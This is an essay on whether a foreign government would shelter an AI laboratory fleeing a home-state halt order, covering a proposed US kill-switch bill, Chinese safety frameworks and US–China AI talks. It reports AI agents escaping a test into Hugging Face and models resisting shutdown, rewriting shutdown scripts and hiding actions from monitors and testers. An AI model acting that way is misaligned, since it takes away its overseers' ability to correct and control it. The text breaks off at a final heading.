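# Would a Host State Believe a Foreign AI Halt Order? Official Views of AI Danger and the Sheltering of AI Projects

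## Halt orders, host states and three ways to read an order from abroad

Suppose a laboratory has trained an AI system that hides some of its actions from the engineers who monitor it. The laboratory's home government decides the danger is serious and orders the laboratory to shut the system down. The laboratory's leaders think the officials have overreacted. They still have the system's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough computers can run), a staff willing to move and investors who want their money back. So they ask another government for visas, office space and time on a large data centre.

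The instruction in this story is a halt order, a binding government order to stop training, running or providing an AI system. The government that issues it is the home state, the country that gets the letter is a possible host state, and a team that moves to escape the order is a defector. What the host would do is an open question in AI governance, the study of how states and companies keep AI under control. Nobody can answer it from precedent, because no public report up to early December 2026 describes a frontier laboratory (one that builds the most capable general-purpose systems of its time) leaving a country to escape a halt order. Any answer is therefore a forecast, and it depends partly on what the host's leaders believe about the danger and about the government that raised the alarm.

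### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no statute written for halt orders. In Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), lawyers at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore explain that no single federal law governs AI, and that the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 sets up only a voluntary framework for checking the most capable models before release. When the Commerce Department moved against two Anthropic models later that month, it relied on export law.

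The most developed proposal for a purpose-built power is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

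The bill would reach few companies. It would apply only to a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, offers it to outsiders over the internet, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Such a company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from answering, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to use those abilities, in proportion to the incident, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the country's intelligence chief and concluding that a "covered incident" has taken place.

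Four kinds of event count:

- the system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
- it conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it enters a "loss-of-control scenario", which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

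The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can take the matter to a federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion over a year, and other violations up to $2 million a day. These penalties are civil, which is relevant to extradition.

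Several features of the bill matter to a laboratory that is thinking of leaving. The Secretary could use the power only after an incident, although the release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". A foreign official who had read only the release would think the power much wider than it is. Incidents during structured testing do not count, so a repeat of the Hugging Face breach would apparently not trigger the power, as Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* pointed out. Training is not among the listed actions that the Secretary may order a company to stop. The bill also would not cover a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything, unless the department changed the definitions, which it could do every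 year. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights, which investigators need as evidence but which are also what a defector would most want to take abroad.

None of this is law. On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If that fails, he can try again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers, but Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto" in that event (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) describes a kill switch as one of several competing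 ideas, with no clear consensus on which could make it into a final law. A rival Senate bill from the Republican John Kennedy stalled on 16 September, when his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected to fast-tracking it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy's bill would let the companies decide when to use the kill switch, so it would create no halt order.

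### Why an order weakens at the border

A state can pass laws about what people do abroad, but it cannot send inspectors into another country to enforce them unless that country agrees. The Kill Switch Act stays within this limit, since it would let Homeland Security investigate outside the United States only "consistent with applicable law".

The limit would matter a great deal here, because the bill depends on the company even at home. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company itself would carry out the order, and the department would get no direct access to its servers. Officials would then verify the shutdown through audits, operating data and site visits. That works on a company with offices, servers and bank accounts in the country. If the people who were supposed to shut the system down have left with a copy of it, the department has nobody to instruct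 and no site to inspect. TJ Marlin, who runs the security firm Guardrail Technologies, made a related point in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, saying that bad actors "can run open or foreign copies no US order can reach". He was talking about criminals, but the same holds for a laboratory that has moved abroad.

The home state still has indirect tools. It can seize whatever the team left behind, forbid its own firms to do business with the team, and restrict the supply of advanced chips to whoever takes it in. The United States already uses chip controls against firms in third countries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of 16 November aimed at a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later the Commerce Department put the Singapore-based data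 centre company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Neither step concerned a halt order, but they suggest what a host might face if Washington were the home state and cared enough.

### Degrees of shelter

A host state shelters a project when it lets the project continue after the home state has ordered it to stop. It can do this without announcing a decision. The most passive host does nothing. The team rents offices and cloud computers as any foreign firm would, and the ministries answer the home state's requests for help slowly or not at all. A more active host openly refuses to collect the fine through its courts or hand over documents. The next step is to grant things that require official approval, such as residence permits or an operating licence, and the step after that is to provide public money, electricity and computers.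 The most active host approaches the team first, recruits it soon after the order, and promises to protect it from foreign lawsuits.

How much shelter a team needs depends on what it wants to do. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it did, so a small team that only wants to keep its model running might just need officials to ignore it. Training a successor with $100 million of computing, the point at which the Kill Switch Act starts to apply, would take a very large number of chips for a long time. The host government is unlikely to miss a project of that size, and the project is unlikely to get far if the government objects. A laboratory that wants to stay at the frontier therefore probably needs a senior official's approval.

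"Elites" here means the leaders, senior officials, advisers and heads of large businesses who could approve a request or talk others out of it. A request like the one in the opening story would probably come in private and want a quick answer, so these people would carry more weight than public opinion, at least at the start. They may disagree with one another. In the American debate, the Associated Press quotes Senator Bernie Sanders calling it "insane" to go on building a technology that experts say we cannot control, while Trump bristles at anything that could hinder an industry he regards as critical to global competition. Among business heads, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. A host's elite is likely to be divided too, in which case its answer would depend a good deal on who receives the request.

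### Three dangers under one word

When such people call AI dangerous, they may have quite different things in mind.

Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and cannot be stopped. The Kill Switch Act sets a lower bar, since a system that alters its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission would qualify even if somebody then switched it off. A host that takes in the team also takes in the system, and if the system escapes, the host's own networks may well be the first to suffer. People disagree about what counts as loss of control, though. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, said the system in the Hugging Face breach "was directed to do something, and then did it". On that account, the breach showed a security problem,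 which a host could fix.

Misuse is the risk that people use an obedient system to do harm, for example to break into computers or help build a biological weapon. Rep. Ted Lieu's office cites both kinds of danger in one paragraph, which mentions OpenAI's agent, which escaped its test, and Anthropic's models, whose hacking skills worried the Commerce Department. A foreign official has reason to separate them, because a host that worries only about misuse may think it can vet the users itself. It may even want the hacking skills for its own security services.

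Dependence on foreign technology is the risk of relying on AI that another government can cut off. The lawyers in Slaughter and May's interview say that the American measures of June 2026 have amplified this fear abroad, and they advise companies that rely on a single US provider for critical work to prepare contingency plans. For a government with this fear, a frontier laboratory looking for a host country is an opportunity to gain sovereign AI, meaning capacity that the state controls and no foreign government can switch off. So a minister can sincerely call AI a grave danger and still want the laboratory.

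### Credible warning, honest mistake or pretext

The host also has to decide what to make of the order itself. It can read it in one of three ways.

The host state may take the order as a credible warning, believing that the home state is honest and the danger is real. Some politicians outside the United States already take such dangers seriously. Computer Weekly reported that in May 2026 the British Labour MP Alex Sobel, with support from several other MPs, backed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the British government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. These MPs do not speak for the government, but an official who wanted that power at home would easily understand a similar order from abroad.

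The host may instead think the home state is sincere but has the facts wrong. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has made a similar argument in the American debate. In remarks that Giella quotes, he said AI systems had not reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and that talk of a shutdown mechanism showed "how nontechnical various people are". He wanted mandatory monitoring instead. A host's science adviser could say the same about a foreign halt order without accusing anybody of bad faith, and could propose to take in the laboratory and monitor it properly.

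Or the host may believe the order uses safety as a pretext for economic or strategic aims. The lawyers whom Slaughter and May interviewed do not allege this, but they list circumstances in which the suspicion could grow. The US government sets its threshold for frontier models through a classified process, so developers may not know what it is. There are also questions about whether a small number of officials make these decisions, and whether their personalities drive the results. A foreign ministry that cannot see the evidence or the standard has to guess at the motive, and it is unlikely to assume good faith if it already regards the home state as a rival.

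A host state has a safety reason to turn the laboratory away only if it reads the halt order as a credible warning. If it reads the order as a mistake, sheltering the project looks harmless, and if it reads the order as a pretext, sheltering the project may look like a justified refusal to be held back. The reading determines whether the host would have to overcome its own fear to shelter the project, but not whether it will shelter it. A government could think the order absurd and still refuse the team because it needs American chips, and another could believe every word of the warning and take the system anyway because it wants what the system can do.

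The three readings are also less clear-cut in practice than on paper, because they combine two questions: whether the home state is sincere and whether the danger is real. A government could use a real danger for selfish ends. A host that noticed the selfish motive might look no further, dismiss the order as a pretext, and take in a system as dangerous as the order claimed. This seems to me the most worrying combination, because the host's correct judgment of the motive would lead it to miss a danger to itself.

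The home state could also be non-Western. Beijing could order a Chinese laboratory to stop, and its founders could ask Singapore, Abu Dhabi or Washington to host it. American officials would then have to judge whether the Chinese government had found something frightening, had misread a test, or was using safety as a pretext to control an unruly company. Many of them would be tempted to believe the last explanation and to take in the laboratory.

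## The view that hosts would see the order as containment

Some people expect foreign officials to dismiss an American halt order as politics, just as American officials might dismiss a Chinese one. They think a host would see the order as containment, an effort by one state to stop another from catching up in power or technology. A host that took in the team might then feel that it was only claiming what a stronger country had tried to keep from it.

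The argument runs like this:

1. A halt freezes the current ranking, because whoever is ahead when work stops stays ahead.
2. The state that issues the order is ahead.
3. That state already restricts the chips that others need to catch up.
4. So the order is one more way to keep others behind, and safety is the cover for it.

### How a halt could freeze the ranking

A halt order binds one laboratory in one country, so its foreign rivals could carry on and overtake it. The laboratories would keep their ranking only if the followers slowed down when the leader did, or if every laboratory in the world stopped.

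There is some evidence that Chinese AI progress would slow if American firms slowed down. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, collects the estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It also estimates that Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap that Epoch measured. If American firms held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese firms would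 have to wait six months longer to distill it, and the gap might barely change.

The article is meant to reassure American regulators that they could slow their own industry without losing the lead to China. But an official in Beijing could conclude from the same figures that the leading country can call for caution while giving up very little.

These rough estimates cover the whole American industry. An order against a single laboratory would probably move the national ranking even less, since its American competitors would keep working. But the order holds a host in its current place more directly, because the home state is asking it to pass up a rare chance to jump several places at once by taking in a relocating frontier laboratory.

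The claim that the issuer is ahead fits the United States and hardly any other country. It would be hard to accuse Canada, for example, of ordering a laboratory to stop in order to protect first place. The American lead has also narrowed, which strengthens the suspicion that a US order would be meant to protect it. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told Qi that once "it gets harder to stay ahead, you want everyone else to slow down".

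Washington's chip restrictions are public, and it tightened them again in November, but the policy is less consistent than the argument assumes. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Trump has kept the controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200. As of September, his administration had also held back from sanctioning Chinese firms for distillation. A foreign ministry looking for a pattern of containment will still find one, as some American analysts have. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the US approach as "zero-sum, secretive, defined by denial and containment".

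### Amodei's essay and Beijing's reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down (Amodei 2026). He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

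His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training, and that it would give more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI".

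Amodei also asked policymakers not to sell China advanced AI chips, to crack down on smuggling and to prevent unauthorised distillation. According to NDTV, he wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a version of a Global Times report published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him predicting that such measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier". Elon Musk also backed the proposal.

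Replies came from Beijing in less than two days. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a Sunday editorial in Global Times that called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper objected most to the order of Amodei's proposals. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reports that the editorial accused him of wanting to strangle Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown with Beijing afterwards, once the gap had widened.

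When a reporter asked about the essay on Monday, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The same day China Daily, another state newspaper, called the stance of Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Its editorial, quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, compared their plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

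The accusation of containment came from the newspapers. Guo's answer was milder, and China Daily itself recommended cooperation on problems that neither country could manage alone. That same day, a Chinese standards body warned of some of the dangers that Amodei had described. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet on 24 September. Editorials published just before a summit are partly bargaining, so these are better evidence of what Beijing wanted people to hear than of what its officials think in private.

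Some people in China do believe it, though. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, who wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply. The post went viral and drew overwhelming support on Chinese technology forums. In Zhang's account, political analysts in Beijing explain American actions through balance sheets and polls and expect to find a coordinated plot against China, so they often miss how sincerely many Americans hold their views. Zhang once explained to a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years that Amodei supports export controls on China because he thinks democracies should lead in a technology this powerful. The acquaintance found this almost too simple to believe.

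Amodei has an explanation for joining safety to chip controls. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were neck and neck at every stage, both would have rational reasons to keep pushing, because the technology has so much economic and military value. On that reasoning, a large lead would allow the leader to slow down. Even if he is right and entirely honest, he would be asking China to cooperate on safety while refusing to sell it chips, and a government that only wanted to stay ahead would do the same. Beijing therefore has a very hard time telling whether safety is the Americans' reason for wanting the lead or a pretext for it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described the Chinese side of the problem in an Associated Press report, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*. If China is supposed to cooperate on frontier safety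 while the United States restricts its computing, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Amodei has since continued to pair safety coordination with export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he again proposed to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls" (Amodei, 2026).

None of this was a reaction to a halt order. Amodei runs a company and wanted all the leading firms to slow down together, whereas a halt order would come from a government and bind one firm. But the order would reach people who already saw American AI policy as containment. Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) appeared a year and a half before the essay. In *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, published in China Daily in June 2026, Wang and Zhang (2026)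 wrote that the American order on Anthropic's models echoed the Cold War. The Chinese press would probably explain the next order the same way.

### Kicking away the ladder

The economist Ha-Joon Chang raised a similar suspicion about trade and industrial policy in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002). He argued that Britain, the United States and other rich countries built up their industries behind tariffs and subsidies, then pressed poorer countries to do without them. Applied to AI, the complaint would be that American laboratories reached the frontier while almost no law constrained them, and that Washington saw a need for limits only when others were catching up.

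The comparison with tariffs is imperfect because one country's tariffs rarely endanger people in another, while an AI system that escapes its operators might. A rule on AI may therefore be a good one even if it arrives late and suits the leading country. But a finance minister who has spent a career hearing advice that suits leading countries may not be persuaded by this distinction.

Indian writers often call the grievance "technology denial", a phrase associated with the nuclear and missile controls India faced after its 1974 nuclear test. Raj Shekhar, who works on responsible AI at India's software industry association, made a similar argument about a rule the Biden administration issued in its last days. The rule restricted exports of American AI chips and model weights to about 150 countries, including India, despite its strategic partnership with Washington. Shekhar thought the restrictions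 would breed "a climate of fear and distrust" and push countries to put their own development ahead of safety. The Trump administration dropped the rule in 2025, but friendly governments had seen how easily Washington could restrict their access.

Shekhar does not object to export controls in general. He calls the earlier ones, aimed mainly at China, "understandable", and suggests that Washington offer chips and infrastructure in return for cooperation on AI safety. A government that shared his views would probably not accuse the United States of containment. It would be more likely to ask for the evidence behind a halt order, and perhaps for chips, before turning the laboratory away.

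Who decides also matters. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, written for India's Business Standard, worries that countries outside the contest between Washington and Beijing will have less influence over the rules. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes that the power to restrict the most dangerous systems should belong to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition. By that standard, a national halt order would lack authority abroad even if the officials behind it were sincere.

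### Quoting Americans against an American order

A host that wanted to dismiss an American order could quote American leaders instead of Chinese editorials. On the Monday after Amodei's essay, Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that robots and AI would not be taking over. "The whole thing is a hoax," he said, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. The same day he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy", KPBS reported. The next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the country could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

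Hosts could also quote critics of the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. Sputnik reprinted a remark by the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said that Amodei was making the case for concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". A host could use these remarks against an order that stopped one of Anthropic's competitors, but they would be awkward to use against an order that stopped Anthropic.

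How much the politicians' words would help the host depends on who signed the order. If Trump's own administration signed it, the host could ask why a president who had called the danger a hoax suddenly believed in it, and could offer rivalry with China as the answer. American diplomats could reasonably reply that a president so reluctant would presumably act only on strong evidence. If a later president signed it, the host could say that much of the American political class had rejected the idea that AI was dangerous. It might also expect the next administration to drop the order, and so shelter the team for a few years in the hope that Washington would lose interest.

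But Trump and Johnson oppose a slowdown because they think it would help China. A host that believed them would have to conclude that an American halt weakens America rather than containing its rivals. The experts in Qi's article avoid this conclusion by arguing that both camps want to preserve American dominance and differ only over method. But if a slowdown and a refusal to slow down both count as containment, the theory doesn't help a host judge any particular order.

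### Why would a leader stop its own laboratory?

This is the main objection to the containment view. A government that wants to stay ahead has every reason to restrict foreigners, but it seems perverse to close one of the laboratories that put it ahead. Many people outside China see it this way. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump on this point even though the issue was only a slowdown, which would set a country back far less than a halt.

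In September, Chinese commentators could deny that anyone would make a sacrifice. Ma told Qi that "No company will actually slow down", and that each wanted the others to slow while it kept running. That was a reasonable suspicion about a voluntary plan. It would be harder to maintain about a halt order, because the team asking for visas would be proof that somebody had been made to stop. Anyone who still called the order containment would need to explain why the home state might accept the loss.

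The loss to the home state might be small, because it has other laboratories. If Washington stopped one of its frontier companies, the others would take on its customers and probably some of its engineers, and the country would still lead. This is a reasonable point about the United States, which has several leading companies, but not about a country with a single frontier laboratory. Even in the American case, it explains only why the government could accept the loss. The host would still need to suppose a motive for the order, such as favouritism towards a competitor or a quarrel with the company's owners. An order issued for such domestic reasons would be a pretext but not containment. The host might not care about the difference, since either way it would see no safety reason to refuse the team.

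A host could also see the order as a way to keep know-how at home. A ChinaTalk article uses the cycling term "drafting" for what followers gain by staying close behind the leader: distilled outputs, proven methods, and training data that gets cheaper with time. Followers lose some of this when a leading laboratory stops offering a model to outsiders. The article's author thinks long delays before release would probably preserve the American lead and might even widen it. An order that cut off outside users while the laboratory kept working internally could therefore serve containment very well.

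The reply fails for an order that stops the work altogether, because engineers with nothing to do at home have a strong reason to leave and take what they know with them. A government whose real aim was to keep knowledge in the country would do better to let the laboratory run and control its exports.

The host might also suspect a takeover, in which officials declare a system dangerous, stop the company from using it, and later run it themselves. Governments could plausibly come to see AI companies as strategic assets. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that talk of danger turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure". He meant that this raises the company's value and its importance to policymakers, though the same status could tempt a government to take control. But the host would have to decide whether to shelter the team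 before it could see what the home state did with the system, so without other evidence of a planned takeover it would be guessing.

The replies are therefore strongest for an order with exceptions. A well-informed host could defend the containment reading if the home state cut off foreign customers but let its own agencies keep the system, or stopped public access but let the training continue. If the order stopped everyone, including the home state's own military and intelligence services, it would be much harder to explain how the home state expected to gain.

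The wording of a halt order could matter a great deal, and the AI Kill Switch Act would leave room for a host to see an order as containment. The bill does not restrict training and has the company keep the weights, so a foreign official who already suspected containment would notice that the public could lose access to a model while the company that built it trained the next one.

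## The view that hosts would accept that the danger is real

While Chinese newspapers were attacking Amodei's essay, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published its own warning that AI might escape human control. It drafted the document under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Documents like this are the best evidence for the view that host states would turn away a halted laboratory. People who hold this view argue that a government can distrust American motives and still fear the same AI systems, and that it will not want systems it fears running in its own data centres.

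### China's warnings since 2024

TC260 has issued its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and the passages on loss of control have become more concrete each time. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the first two versions. In 2024 the committee wrote that it could not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In 2025 it added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and it made "preventing loss of control" one of its principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to threats to human survival.

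The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warns in its preface of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. It says AI already shows signs of this, and that whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human control "demands attention and vigilance", in the translation carried by The Straits Times. A later box cites industry reports of models that refused a user's instruction to stop and rewrote or disabled the script that would have shut them down. The reports also describe other models that hid what they had done from testers, and some that broke out of a test and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

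Two of these behaviours, resisting shutdown and concealing actions from monitors, would also count as covered incidents under the American Kill Switch Act. If Washington stopped a laboratory for either one, Chinese regulators could find the same behaviour on their own government's list of risks, and would find it hard to claim that the Americans had invented the problem.

The remedies are milder than the warnings, and none of the measures described here stops a company from developing a model. China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) summarises them as continual testing, ways to trace faults, emergency response, and outside checks on companies' self-assessments. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, under an appendix on AI agents, operators should give each agent an identity and as few permissions as possible, and have a human approve risky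 actions.

The framework's principles also lean towards development. They make AI innovation the first priority and recommend regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials that leave room for mistakes. The passages that come closest to a halt call for timely action against risks to national security or human survival, and for work on common rules about catastrophic risks. A regulator who wanted to stop a project could cite those passages, but the framework is not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in Hangzhou.com.cn's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators could still use it as a yardstick for companies.

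China requires public AI services to pass a security review and register before launch (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The government is also drafting a compulsory safety standard for AI agents (Outlook India, *AI 'Breaking Loose'*). A laboratory that moved to China would therefore need official approval to serve the public, but it might not face the same check if it only continued its research.

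Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service as Minister of State Security, published an article on AI in the internet regulator's magazine on 13 September. He is much more powerful than a standards committee, but his article is weaker evidence for this view. Martin counts six risks in it, the first of which is that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours. Chen also names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in hacking ability, but he doesn't accuse anyone of using them against China.

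In response, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen wants a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, stronger security reviews, and laws that cover AI from research to use. He also asks for more research into chips. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he writes that AI must be "treated as a strategic industry". Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that he did not mention the American calls for a slowdown. China Daily's summary contains no call to stop development either.

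Chen mostly fears what foreigners might do to China with AI. An official with that fear might suspect that a fleeing American laboratory was a spying operation, or might want its hacking skills for his own service. Fear of a system that nobody controls would give him a much clearer reason to refuse the laboratory shelter, and TC260 expresses that fear more fully than Chen does. Xi Jinping also touched on it at a conference in Shanghai in July, when he said that AI should "always remain under human control".

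### The US–China talks

If the United States ordered one of its laboratories to stop, it would need a way to explain the danger to other governments. It now has the beginnings of one with China, because Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao Qian, 2026) reports that the two governments had held no such talks since May 2024. Xiao, who works on security at Tsinghua University, thinks the two countries are beginning to agree at least that AI safety matters.

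The clearest written text is a White House fact sheet from Xi's visit to Washington in September, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. It announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. It did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The fact sheet is also the US government's own description of what both sides agreed.

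The source for the November launch is a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an American audience that the dialogue had begun and that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also reports his hope that the two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

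The evidence is thinner still for what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, found that no written statement from the talks included this. When Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House published the commitment. Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement concerns armed forces, so a host could keep humans in charge of its military decisions and still take in a civilian laboratory.

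For a halt order, the incident channel matters more. Washington could use it to tell Beijing why it had stopped a laboratory before the laboratory's founders gave their own version. Chinese officials could then weigh that explanation alongside the American press release and the founders' sales pitch, though they would not have to believe Washington.

### Experts who know the same evidence

Officials who received such a warning would probably ask scientists whether it was true. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas set out the idea of an epistemic community, a network of specialists, often in several countries, who share values, an account of what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. Leaders who face an unfamiliar problem turn to these specialists to learn how serious it is and what their country stands to lose. The specialists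 gain influence inside ministries, and because their colleagues abroad give similar advice, rival governments can adopt similar policies without trusting one another.

Haas himself studied pollution in the Mediterranean. Algeria at first suspected that environmental rules would keep poorer countries from industrialising, a suspicion much like the containment view of AI. It later supported the joint clean-up plan, and Haas gave much of the credit to ecologists who had gained influence in its government.

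AI has at least the start of an international network of experts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed and for which over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Its second edition appeared in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That edition concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities to escape human control, although they were improving in relevant ways, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely an escape was.

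This network also produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which grew out of a 2025 conference. Its contributors sorted research problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. They also looked for work that rival countries would gain from sharing. Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University helped to organise the conference. The two met again in London in April 2026, along with the prominent Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the scientists at that meeting signed a joint statement warning that groups with little technical skill might within a year be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now.

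A policy network also links China and the United States. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, report that Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since 2019. Each side has also published three reports on the meaning of AI terms. These definitions matter because two governments can hardly discuss whether a model is out of control if they mean different things by the phrase. If Washington shared its test results, Beijing could show them to people who knew the methods and perhaps knew some of the testers.

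The network is weakest on the last item in Haas's list, a shared policy. The ecologists he studied had a clean-up plan to promote. The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the Singapore Consensus sets out a research agenda. The London statement calls for joint action, but against cyberattacks and biological misuse. None of these texts commits its signatories to the view that a government should stop a laboratory, or that other countries should respect a decision to do so.

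Dong Ting (2025), who works at the same Tsinghua centre as Xiao, gives a less hopeful account of the experts' influence. In *人工智能的最大风险是什么?*, Dong observes that specialists everywhere recognise the risks and call for cooperation, while states compete as hard as before. One reason may be that countries and companies are also competing to define AI risk in ways that suit them. Dong regards this as a stage of learning under uncertainty. But a minister who agreed that definitions of AI risk are shaped by such interests could discount the foreign experts along with the foreign government.

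### The Hugging Face breach

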